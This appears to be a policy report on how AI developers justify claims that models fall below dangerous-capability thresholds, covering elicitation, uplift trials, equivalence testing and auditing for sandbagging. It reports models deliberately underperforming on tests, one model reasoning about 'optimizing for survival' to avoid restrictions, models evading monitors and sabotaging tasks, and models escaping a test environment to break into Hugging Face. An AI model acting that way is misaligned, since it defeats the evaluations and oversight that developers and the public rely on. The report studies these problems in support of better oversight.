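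Developers often look for a bottleneck, a step that attackers can't currently manage without help. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they may choose the wrong one. A model that fails at thinking up new biological threats, for instance, may still help with other parts of the work. An attacker could also combine two models, using one for ideas and another for practical details, even if each failed the test on its own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that thresholds can be fairly abstract, so turning one into tests takes an enormous amount of threat modeling.

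Weak elicitation is another problem that a larger sample doesn't solve. Running 10,000 clean trials with a bad prompt gives a very precise estimate only of how the model performs with that prompt. In their follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. In early tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws in one common class, before performance on the same benchmark suddenly jumped. This can happen without bad faith, since the first testers may not have known what tools would help. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than switching between versions of a model did.

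The right amount of elicitation depends on the threat. For misuse, testers need to draw out at least as much capability as the attackers they have in mind could. Testers have the advantage of using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but attackers have more time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving a margin for techniques discovered after release, or treating a result as valid for a limited period. If the worry is that an AI system might cause harm on its own, Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers would have to find something close to the true limit of its abilities, and see no way at present to show that testers have done so.

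### A trial with 153 novices

A more direct approach is to run an uplift study in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

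The tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The researchers registered the trial in advance and finalized their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

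Four of the people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without them (6.6%). The table shows the effect of having the models, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. A ratio above 1 means the group with the models did better.

| Task | Difference in success rate, in percentage points | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
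| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the main outcome the p-value is 0.759, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The results still don't rule out meaningful help from the models, because the interval for the main ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

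The interval is so wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

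Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.42-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Their conclusion that the models gave a modest benefit without substantially increasing completed work seems fair.

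*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result for computer-based tasks. In that study, 57 novices worked on biology questions and design problems, some for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The difference in tasks probably explains part of the gap between the studies, since cells can die in ways that exam questions don't capture. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

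Users may also have failed to use the models' full capabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often beat the novices they were supposed to assist. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released more capable ones, so even a clear negative result would not apply to a model released now.

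### Showing that any help is too small to matter

A trial can support the claim that a model gives no meaningful help if researchers design it as an equivalence test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) briefly describes the method. Before collecting data, the researchers declare a margin, which is the largest difference between the two groups that they would be willing to ignore. After the study, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, they may conclude that the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. For a danger threshold, only the upper end of the interval matters, because a model that makes attackers less successful doesn't require extra safeguards.

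Suppose the developer of Model M had run the laboratory trial with Model M and obtained the same numbers. If it had declared in advance that an increase of 5 percentage points would matter, it could not rule out meaningful help, because the interval reaches 6.9 points. A declared margin of 10 points would have let it do so. A developer that wants to release its model therefore has an interest in choosing the larger margin, especially once it has seen the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins that researchers take from their own results as ruling out larger effects but not as establishing equivalence, since nobody decided beforehand that smaller effects were unimportant. Likewise, the conclusion of Hong and colleagues that their data exclude an average effect above 2.6-fold is informative, but it leaves open whether a twofold effect would be acceptable.

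Showing equivalence also takes a larger study. If the true success rate were 6.6% in both groups, a study would need about 420 people per group, by the standard formula, to have a 90% chance of ruling out a 5-point increase. That is more than five times the size of a trial that occupied a laboratory for eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum considers realistic simulations too expensive for every model and suggests using them periodically to learn how much help AI gives in general. Developers would then rely on cheaper tests for each release and use an occasional large trial to check what the results of those tests mean.

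The most common version of the method, called two one-sided tests, dates from the 1980s, according to *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026). Some AI researchers already use it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether adding different kinds of software around a model changes its scores on safety tests. The researchers chose a margin of 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to release a model. Only four of 12 comparisons met this margin. For one kind of software, the overall effect was statistically significant and also within the margin, so it was probably real but too small to matter. Readers of a report that gave only statistical significance could not tell whether the effect was large enough to matter.

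### The assumptions behind a negative claim

Even a large and well-designed study rests on assumptions that its data can't confirm. Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, want developers to state these assumptions and defend them. Three concern the model under test:

1. The developer has considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
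2. A model that fails the test tasks could not carry out the dangerous ones.
3. The testers have drawn out the model's abilities well enough.

They think a developer might be able to justify all three for misuse by people, given enough expert help. They expect this to be much harder for AI systems acting on their own, because a system could find a route to harm that no human thought of and that doesn't require the skills tested.

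A developer that relies on today's tests to warn it before a later model becomes dangerous depends on seven more assumptions. It must have thought of the threats that the next models could pose. Its tests must measure the early warning signs properly and with good elicitation, and dangerous abilities must not appear without those signs. The gap in training compute between the warning and the danger must be large enough. The developer must also track everything that makes models more capable, and its forecasts must be accurate. Barnett and Thiergart consider the tracking feasible, but they don't think anyone can currently justify the claims that warning signs will come first or that the gap is large enough.

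Researchers have made uneven progress since 2024. The assumption about test tasks has received the most direct evidence, from studies by Hong, Zhang and their colleagues that show how far results on a computer can differ from results at a laboratory bench. New theoretical work by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, examines when success on a limited set of tests can guarantee a capability across a family of tasks. In one setting they analyze, the number of tests needed depends on how much the environments in the family differ from one another. Their work could help a developer choose tasks, but it can't show that the family includes the real danger.

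The Frontier Model Forum has described good practice for elicitation, and Kaur's positive controls would let outsiders judge how well elicitation works. The assumption that the developer has thought of every threat still rests mostly on expert judgment.

Researchers and developers have also taken a few steps toward declaring assumptions openly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a test score is always an inference that depends on a theory of what the capability is. They show that reported performance can vary greatly with the evaluator's modeling assumptions, and propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers would record and defend their choices. OpenAI commits in its Frontier Governance Framework to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This comes close to declaring assumptions, though OpenAI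 chooses which conditions to record.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications, except where publication would be dangerous, and have outside experts review them. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, development would have to stop. Barnett and Thiergart say developers can't yet justify several of the assumptions about autonomous AI. A regulator that applied this rule strictly would therefore probably halt work on frontier models now. People who oppose such a halt can still support the publication requirement, because readers need to know which assumptions a negative claim depends on, whether or not a regulator would act on them.

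## Sandbagging by models and by developers

Every negative determination assumes that the testers have drawn out the model's abilities well enough. An honest mistake can lead tests to understate those abilities. Sandbagging is when the model or its developer causes this deliberately. Suppose Model M, which scored 52% on its 200 laboratory questions, could have scored 75%. The table gives three possible explanations.

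| Cause | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Honest under-elicitation | The testers used a poor prompt and never found a better one | Nobody |
| Sandbagging by the model | Model M recognized the test and gave wrong answers to questions it could have answered | Perhaps nobody at the company |
| Sandbagging by the developer | A manager knew that a better prompt raised the score and told the testers not to use it | Someone at the company |

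The system card would report 52% in all three cases. A developer could also train a model to do badly when outsiders test it, in which case both the developer and the model are involved.

Models sometimes underperform without anyone intending it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) warns that developers could cause this by mistake, for example if they try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it. Training a model not to refuse can have a similar effect if it removes open refusals but leaves hidden ones. This is a problem for companies such as OpenAI, which test versions of their models that almost never refuse, because such a version might still answer a question about pathogens badly.

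### Why sandbagging favors a finding of "below"

A model can fail a task it is able to do, but it can't reliably pass a task beyond its ability unless it cheats or has seen the answers. Sandbagging therefore almost always makes a model look less dangerous than it is. A company might want the publicity of announcing a dangerous model, but it would then have to pay for the safeguards.

Suppose Model M's developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance the model is above the threshold. The developer's tests catch 90% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models like Model M, 200 would be dangerous, and the tests would miss 20 of them. The tests would also clear 760 of the 800 harmless models. So 20 of the 780 models with a clean result, or 2.6%, would be dangerous.

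Now suppose that 30% of the dangerous models would sandbag successfully. The tests miss all 60 of these, along with 14 of the other 140, so 74 of the 834 models with a clean result are dangerous, or 8.9%. The developer sees the same clean result as before, but the chance that the model is dangerous is about three and a half times as high. An alarm is still nearly as reliable, since the share of models setting one off that are dangerous falls only from 82% to 76%.

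| Share of dangerous models that sandbag successfully | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance if the tests caught every other dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| 60% | 14.4% | 13.6% |

More trials of the same kind can't solve this problem. Perfect tests would remove all doubt if no model sandbagged, but if 30% of dangerous models did, they would lower the chance of danger only from 8.9% to 7.3%. To lower it much further, the developer needs evidence about sandbagging. The 30% figure is invented, and the top row is the better guide for a reader who thinks models almost never sandbag.

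Weak testing by the developer reduces the share of dangerous models that the tests catch. If the tests caught only half of them, a clean result would leave an 11.6% chance of danger even if no model sandbagged. A reader who believed the developer's claim that the tests catch 90% would calculate a 2.6% chance.

### Whether current models underperform on purpose

Models have shown many of the skills that sandbagging requires, but there is much less evidence that they use those skills in real tests of dangerous abilities. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models recognized that they were being tested, behaved differently as a result, or lowered their performance to match a weaker system's. In some artificial scenarios, models also schemed for strategic reasons. Because researchers designed these experiments to bring out such behavior, the results don't establish how often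 it happens in an ordinary test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, checked its past test runs across a wide variety of models and tasks for overt signs of sandbagging. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a 2025 research update, reports that staff found no evidence of it, though they did find some instances of evaluation awareness and some "soft refusals", in which a model avoids a task without plainly declining. This is fairly good evidence against clumsy sandbagging in the models of that time, but weaker evidence against skillful sandbagging, which would leave no overt signs.

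A model that recognizes a test may still perform at its full ability. Model M would almost certainly recognize a set of 200 multiple-choice questions as a test, so the important question for a benchmark like this is whether recognition lowers the score. Counts of how often models mention being tested give only a minimum for how often they recognize a test, because a model can recognize one without mentioning it.

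Evaluation awareness does more damage to alignment assessments, which examine how a model behaves, than to capability evaluations. A model would pass an alignment assessment even if it behaved well only when it recognized a test. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. This also matters for negative determinations, because a developer might argue that its model has no motive to sandbag and would need the alignment assessment to support that claim.

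Searches for sandbagging may also be getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of models before release, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors typically review a model's actions and the text in which it reasons about them. If that text becomes less informative, finding nothing suspicious in it will be weaker evidence against sandbagging than it was in 2025.

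### How well auditors detect hidden ability

AISI and its partners, including researchers from Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find sandbagging that was known to be present. Taylor and colleagues describe the exercise, in which a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Some underperformed on at least one test, and the others were decoys, which could have odd habits that didn't affect their scores. Each sandbagging model had a password that restored its full performance. To prove that the model had the hidden ability, the password had to raise its score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more.

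A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any decoy was, and they had to give understandable evidence. The teams played a practice game with simple models, then a harder game in two phases.

| Stage | Time allowed | Main methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
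| Practice game | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts and trying different prompts | The auditors missed one of two sandbaggers |
| Final game, phase one | 160 person-hours | The same, plus probes of the models' internal activity | They classified one of five models correctly |
| Final game, phase two | 80 person-hours | Training the models | They classified two of five correctly |

In phase one, the auditors missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three decoys as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have done better on average. The probes, which look for patterns inside a model associated with deception, correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, so the auditors had trouble knowing when to trust them. In phase two, training revealed the sandbagger the auditors had missed.

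Training was also the exercise's clearest success. Whenever the auditors trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test in question, it performed at its full level. The training also improved some of the decoys, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But Model M's developer mainly needs to know what the model can do, and a higher score after training is useful evidence of that whether the model had been hiding the ability or merely needed an example. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* gives a reason the difference still matters, which is that a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

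The method will be harder to use where the danger is greatest. Model M's developer can easily supply the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but it would struggle to supply a flawless solution to a long, open-ended task. Training on some other task may not be enough, since this failed in the exercise with models that sandbagged only on selected tests. Training Model M on harmless laboratory protocols, for example, might not bring out an ability that it hides only on dangerous ones. AISI also notes that outside testers don't always have the access needed to train a model.

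Ten models and one team of auditors are too few to treat "one in five" as a reliable detection rate. Real sandbagging could also be easier or harder to find. The red team trained the behavior directly into its models, so they never had to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have noticed. A model that sandbagged on its own might reveal it in its written reasoning, but it might also resist the training that worked so well on the password-controlled models. The exercise most closely resembles a dishonest developer trying to fool outside evaluators. For that situation, the auditors' poor results are a serious warning, especially since real evaluators often have less access than this team did.

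### Anthropic's argument about covert capabilities

A developer could try to show that its models aren't skilled enough to sandbag without getting caught. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an argument of this kind. It mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2, as of July 15. This part of the report considers the threat that a model might tamper with an organization's systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe, for example by altering the results of safety research.

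The first claim is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". By this Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that it uses to evaluate and control its models. A model with this ability could plan and do harmful things, including failing a test on purpose, without leaving evidence that the company would notice. The rest of the argument builds on this claim:

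1. If the models were severely misaligned in most situations, they would probably have left evidence of it.
2. Anthropic has looked for such evidence in earlier models, in training and in its alignment assessments, and has not found it. Severe misalignment of this kind is therefore very unlikely.
3. Misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is harder to exclude, but current models probably couldn't do everything necessary to turn it into a catastrophe.
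4. A model trying to cause harm would probably need several attempts, and Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch at least one in time for the company to respond.

The lack of evidence in the second step would mean little without the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic had examined two relevant skills in its April risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview: opaque reasoning, which doesn't appear in the text a model writes, and keeping secrets. A model that is poor at both would struggle to plan a convincing failure without anyone noticing.

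Anthropic lists four main limitations of the argument. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and evaluation awareness might be more common. Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model putting less than full effort into safety research is inherently hard to detect, but it thinks such sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

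Anthropic's overall rating of this risk has risen during 2026. In February, the company called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". By April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August rating was "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed that increase to incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

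Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

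The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

### Whether the reasoning is circular

A claim that the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited needs evidence of those limits. Testers get this evidence largely by watching models fail at difficult tasks, but a failure shows a limit only if the model was trying. One reason to think it was trying is that it lacks the skill to fail convincingly, but that is also a claim about limited capabilities. A model able to sandbag on a biology test might also sandbag on a test of how well it keeps secrets.

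Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the model's cooperation in a test, so the reasoning is not entirely circular. Examples are the training method in AISI's exercise and the gradual improvement from one model to the next, starting with models that nobody suspects of being able to fool their testers. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR considered the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. A model hiding much of its ability would more likely have fallen short of the trend, unless its true ability had jumped well above it, and Anthropic admits that sudden jumps are possible.

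Everyday work also provides evidence about whether a model is sandbagging. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data. To hide its programming ability, the model would have to consistently do worse at work that Anthropic trains it to do well. This argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because almost no legitimate user asks a model to help build one. A model could hide that ability without doing worse at its ordinary work, so low scores on biological tests deserve more suspicion than low scores on programming tests.

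Limits on capability have also become hard to establish because the tests are too easy. A model that passes nearly all of them isn't sandbagging on those tests, but its results don't show the upper limit of its capabilities. METR could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities with its 38 tasks. It thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time, tests and information to be confident. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

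By November, METR was questioning one of these limits directly. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come well before a catastrophe. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. An argument that risk is low because capabilities are limited will therefore have to be renewed often, and is likely to be harder to support each time.

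### Developers who test weakly on purpose

A developer that wants to release a model has little financial reason to test it well. Better elicitation takes expert time and computing power, and in a test for a dangerous ability it can only move the score toward the threshold. The people who run the tests usually work for the developer. A team can keep the score low without falsifying anything if it stops looking for better prompts once the score is comfortably below the threshold.

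Other incentives discourage companies from understating a model's abilities. Companies want to show customers how capable their models are, and a model that leads the field in programming but does badly on hacking tests would raise questions. An outside tester may also find the understated ability after release and embarrass the company. Both incentives are weaker for biological weapons, because customers don't choose a model for its weapons knowledge and few outsiders can test for it safely.

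Evidence that a test was weak does not prove that the developer sandbagged. If an outside biologist got Model M to score 75% using the same questions and a better prompt, that would prove the developer had underestimated the model, but the developer might have been careless, short of time or less skilled. Proving intent would take something like an internal message or a test log showing that staff had obtained the higher score and not reported it. A former employee's account of such a decision would be a serious allegation, but it would remain unproven without records or other witnesses.

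The 2026 disputes between METR and Anthropic don't meet that standard. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence and disagreed with some of its conclusions, which is different from accusing it of deliberately weak testing. The November disagreement was about a threshold that Anthropic itself describes as difficult to apply, and careful people could reach different conclusions from the same data.

### What disclosure can reveal about sandbagging

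Disclosure works best against developers who test weakly, because a detailed report often shows signs of poor testing. Readers can see how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and whether the testers trained it on the task. The results of a positive control would help them judge the testers. If the model has been released, outsiders can repeat the harmless tests and compare scores. But registering a weak test in advance doesn't make it stronger, and none of these measures reveals why the developer chose the test.

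If a model is sandbagging, its developer can disclose everything it knows and still mislead readers, because the model has fooled the developer too. Publishing the full transcripts might not help much, since the auditors in AISI's exercise read the transcripts and still missed a sandbagger. Publishing the model's scores from before and after training on correct answers would be more useful. A large rise would give readers reason not to rely on the original score, while no rise would give them some reason to trust it, at least for the tasks that the training covered.

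Readers also may not see the most important evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive nonpublic data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred, but readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to those conclusions. Withheld material can also change what reviewers conclude. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

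## What developers have disclosed about their negative determinations

Companies have published several negative determinations, with very different amounts of evidence. The five main cases here come from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Two involve complaints by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' releases with their safety promises.

| Model | What the developer decided | Evidence it published | What an outsider could check |
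|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the AI research threshold | Partly subjective assessments, and a separate report on sabotage | The reasoning in the sabotage report |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Not capable of working alone for long periods | A mention of indirect tests and expert opinion | Very little, because OpenAI had no cutoff |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Unknown, for the risk of losing control of the model | Test results for Astra, but no risk rating | Some of the results, but not whether OpenAI made a decision |
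| GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical for cybersecurity, then definitely Critical | Test scores and working attacks | Whether the software flaws it found are real |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the higher biological threshold | Experts' ratings and participants' estimates | The reasoning, but not the underlying work |

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for models that can fully automate entry-level AI research. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. But Anthropic was finding it harder to conclude with confidence that a model was below the threshold, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, on February 10.

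A sabotage report covers much the same danger as an affirmative case, so even if Anthropic was wrong about the threshold, the public still received an analysis of the danger, and METR could criticize it the following month. Outsiders were less able to check the determination itself, because it rested partly on judgments that Anthropic called subjective.

Anthropic also had a strong incentive to find its models below the thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original policy, said that it had put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to conclude that its models weren't capable enough to cross them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Crossing certain thresholds would have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result,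 but his account is useful evidence because he knows the policy well and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after it published the sabotage report.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But the model had passed the cutoffs on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so the company could not rule it out. OpenAI added safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring conversations for dangerous requests.

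The dispute was about other safeguards, against a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research while the company uses it internally. OpenAI decided that its framework didn't require these, because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It acknowledged having no robust tests or cutoffs for this ability and relying on proxies such as the benchmark TerminalBench. The company was already monitoring internal use of the model, but not in a way that could stop a harmful action in time. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

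The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore violated SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework called for misalignment safeguards in a model with High cybersecurity capability, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since its previous, less advanced model topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the group's view, if OpenAI found its own wording ambiguous, it needed to fix the wording ahead of the launch. The project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Companies can choose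 and change their own safety plans, as long as they don't violate them or lie about them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" and that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said in a note in the system card that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed OpenAI's full testing and governance process. The spokesperson added that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on the proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

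Other readers of the framework sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

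OpenAI's system card contains evidence both for and against the model's autonomy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, saw the model produce novel results on difficult security tasks even after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI thought that simulated attacks on computer networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security lab Irregular tested whether it could plan and carry out attacks in several stages, the model solved none of the challenges. An outsider can't tell how OpenAI weighed these results, or what proxy score would have changed its decision.

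OpenAI also applied two different burdens of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. For long-range autonomy, it accepted that the model had not demonstrated the ability, even though it didn't consider the tests robust. If it had used the cybersecurity rule for both, it would probably have had to apply the misalignment safeguards. This doesn't show that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. But the published evidence supports only the claim that nobody had seen the ability, not that OpenAI had ruled it out.

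OpenAI said it could rule out High capability for AI self-improvement, a level it equates with a strong mid-career research engineer. One test asked the model to reproduce changes to a large internal codebase. Another asked it to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model did about as well as its predecessor on the codebase test and slightly worse on the diagnostic test. These tasks are realistic, but outsiders can't repeat them, and OpenAI doesn't say what score would have kept it from ruling the capability out.

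The card also gives a reason for caution about low scores, because the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall, and OpenAI mentions no sandbagging on the self-improvement tests. OpenAI was already treating the model as High for biology, so low scores there didn't exempt it from any safeguards. Still, this is more direct evidence than the artificial scenarios discussed earlier that a released model may underperform on capability tests without being trained to.

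OpenAI also used the card to explain why earlier models had fallen short of High for cybersecurity. In November 2025, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card had placed that model below High and correctly predicted that a model would soon cross the threshold. The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short because, according to OpenAI, it did not operate consistently enough. OpenAI associates consistency with a benchmark of flaws in web applications, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. The benchmark has 34 challenges, each run three times, so the scores differ by about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. The models differed more clearly in the simulated networks, where GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12.

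### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra

The Midas Project's next complaint concerned ratings that OpenAI had not published. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI committed to sorting the risks of each new model into tiers, with different protections for each tier. In September, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for its major releases since then, which were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. It emphasized loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human control, because OpenAI had recently been warning about it.

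OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It told the reporters that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI did not say in its answer whether it had assigned the tiers.

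The missing label matters little for biological weapons, because a reader can translate High into Tier 2 and Critical into Tier 3. It matters more for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so readers have no other rating to translate.

The system card for Astra gives no loss-of-control rating. OpenAI may have assigned a tier internally without publishing it, or it may never have assigned one. Readers of the system card can't tell which happened, but a regulator could find out by asking for a dated internal record. If OpenAI did assign a tier, a duty to publish determinations would fix the problem. If it didn't, a rule would also have to require the company to reach a decision on each threshold.

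OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes sabotage tasks without the monitors noticing. Outsiders can use these findings to form an opinion about the risk. But the overview doesn't give a loss-of-control tier, so they can't check whether OpenAI applied the protections that the tier would require.

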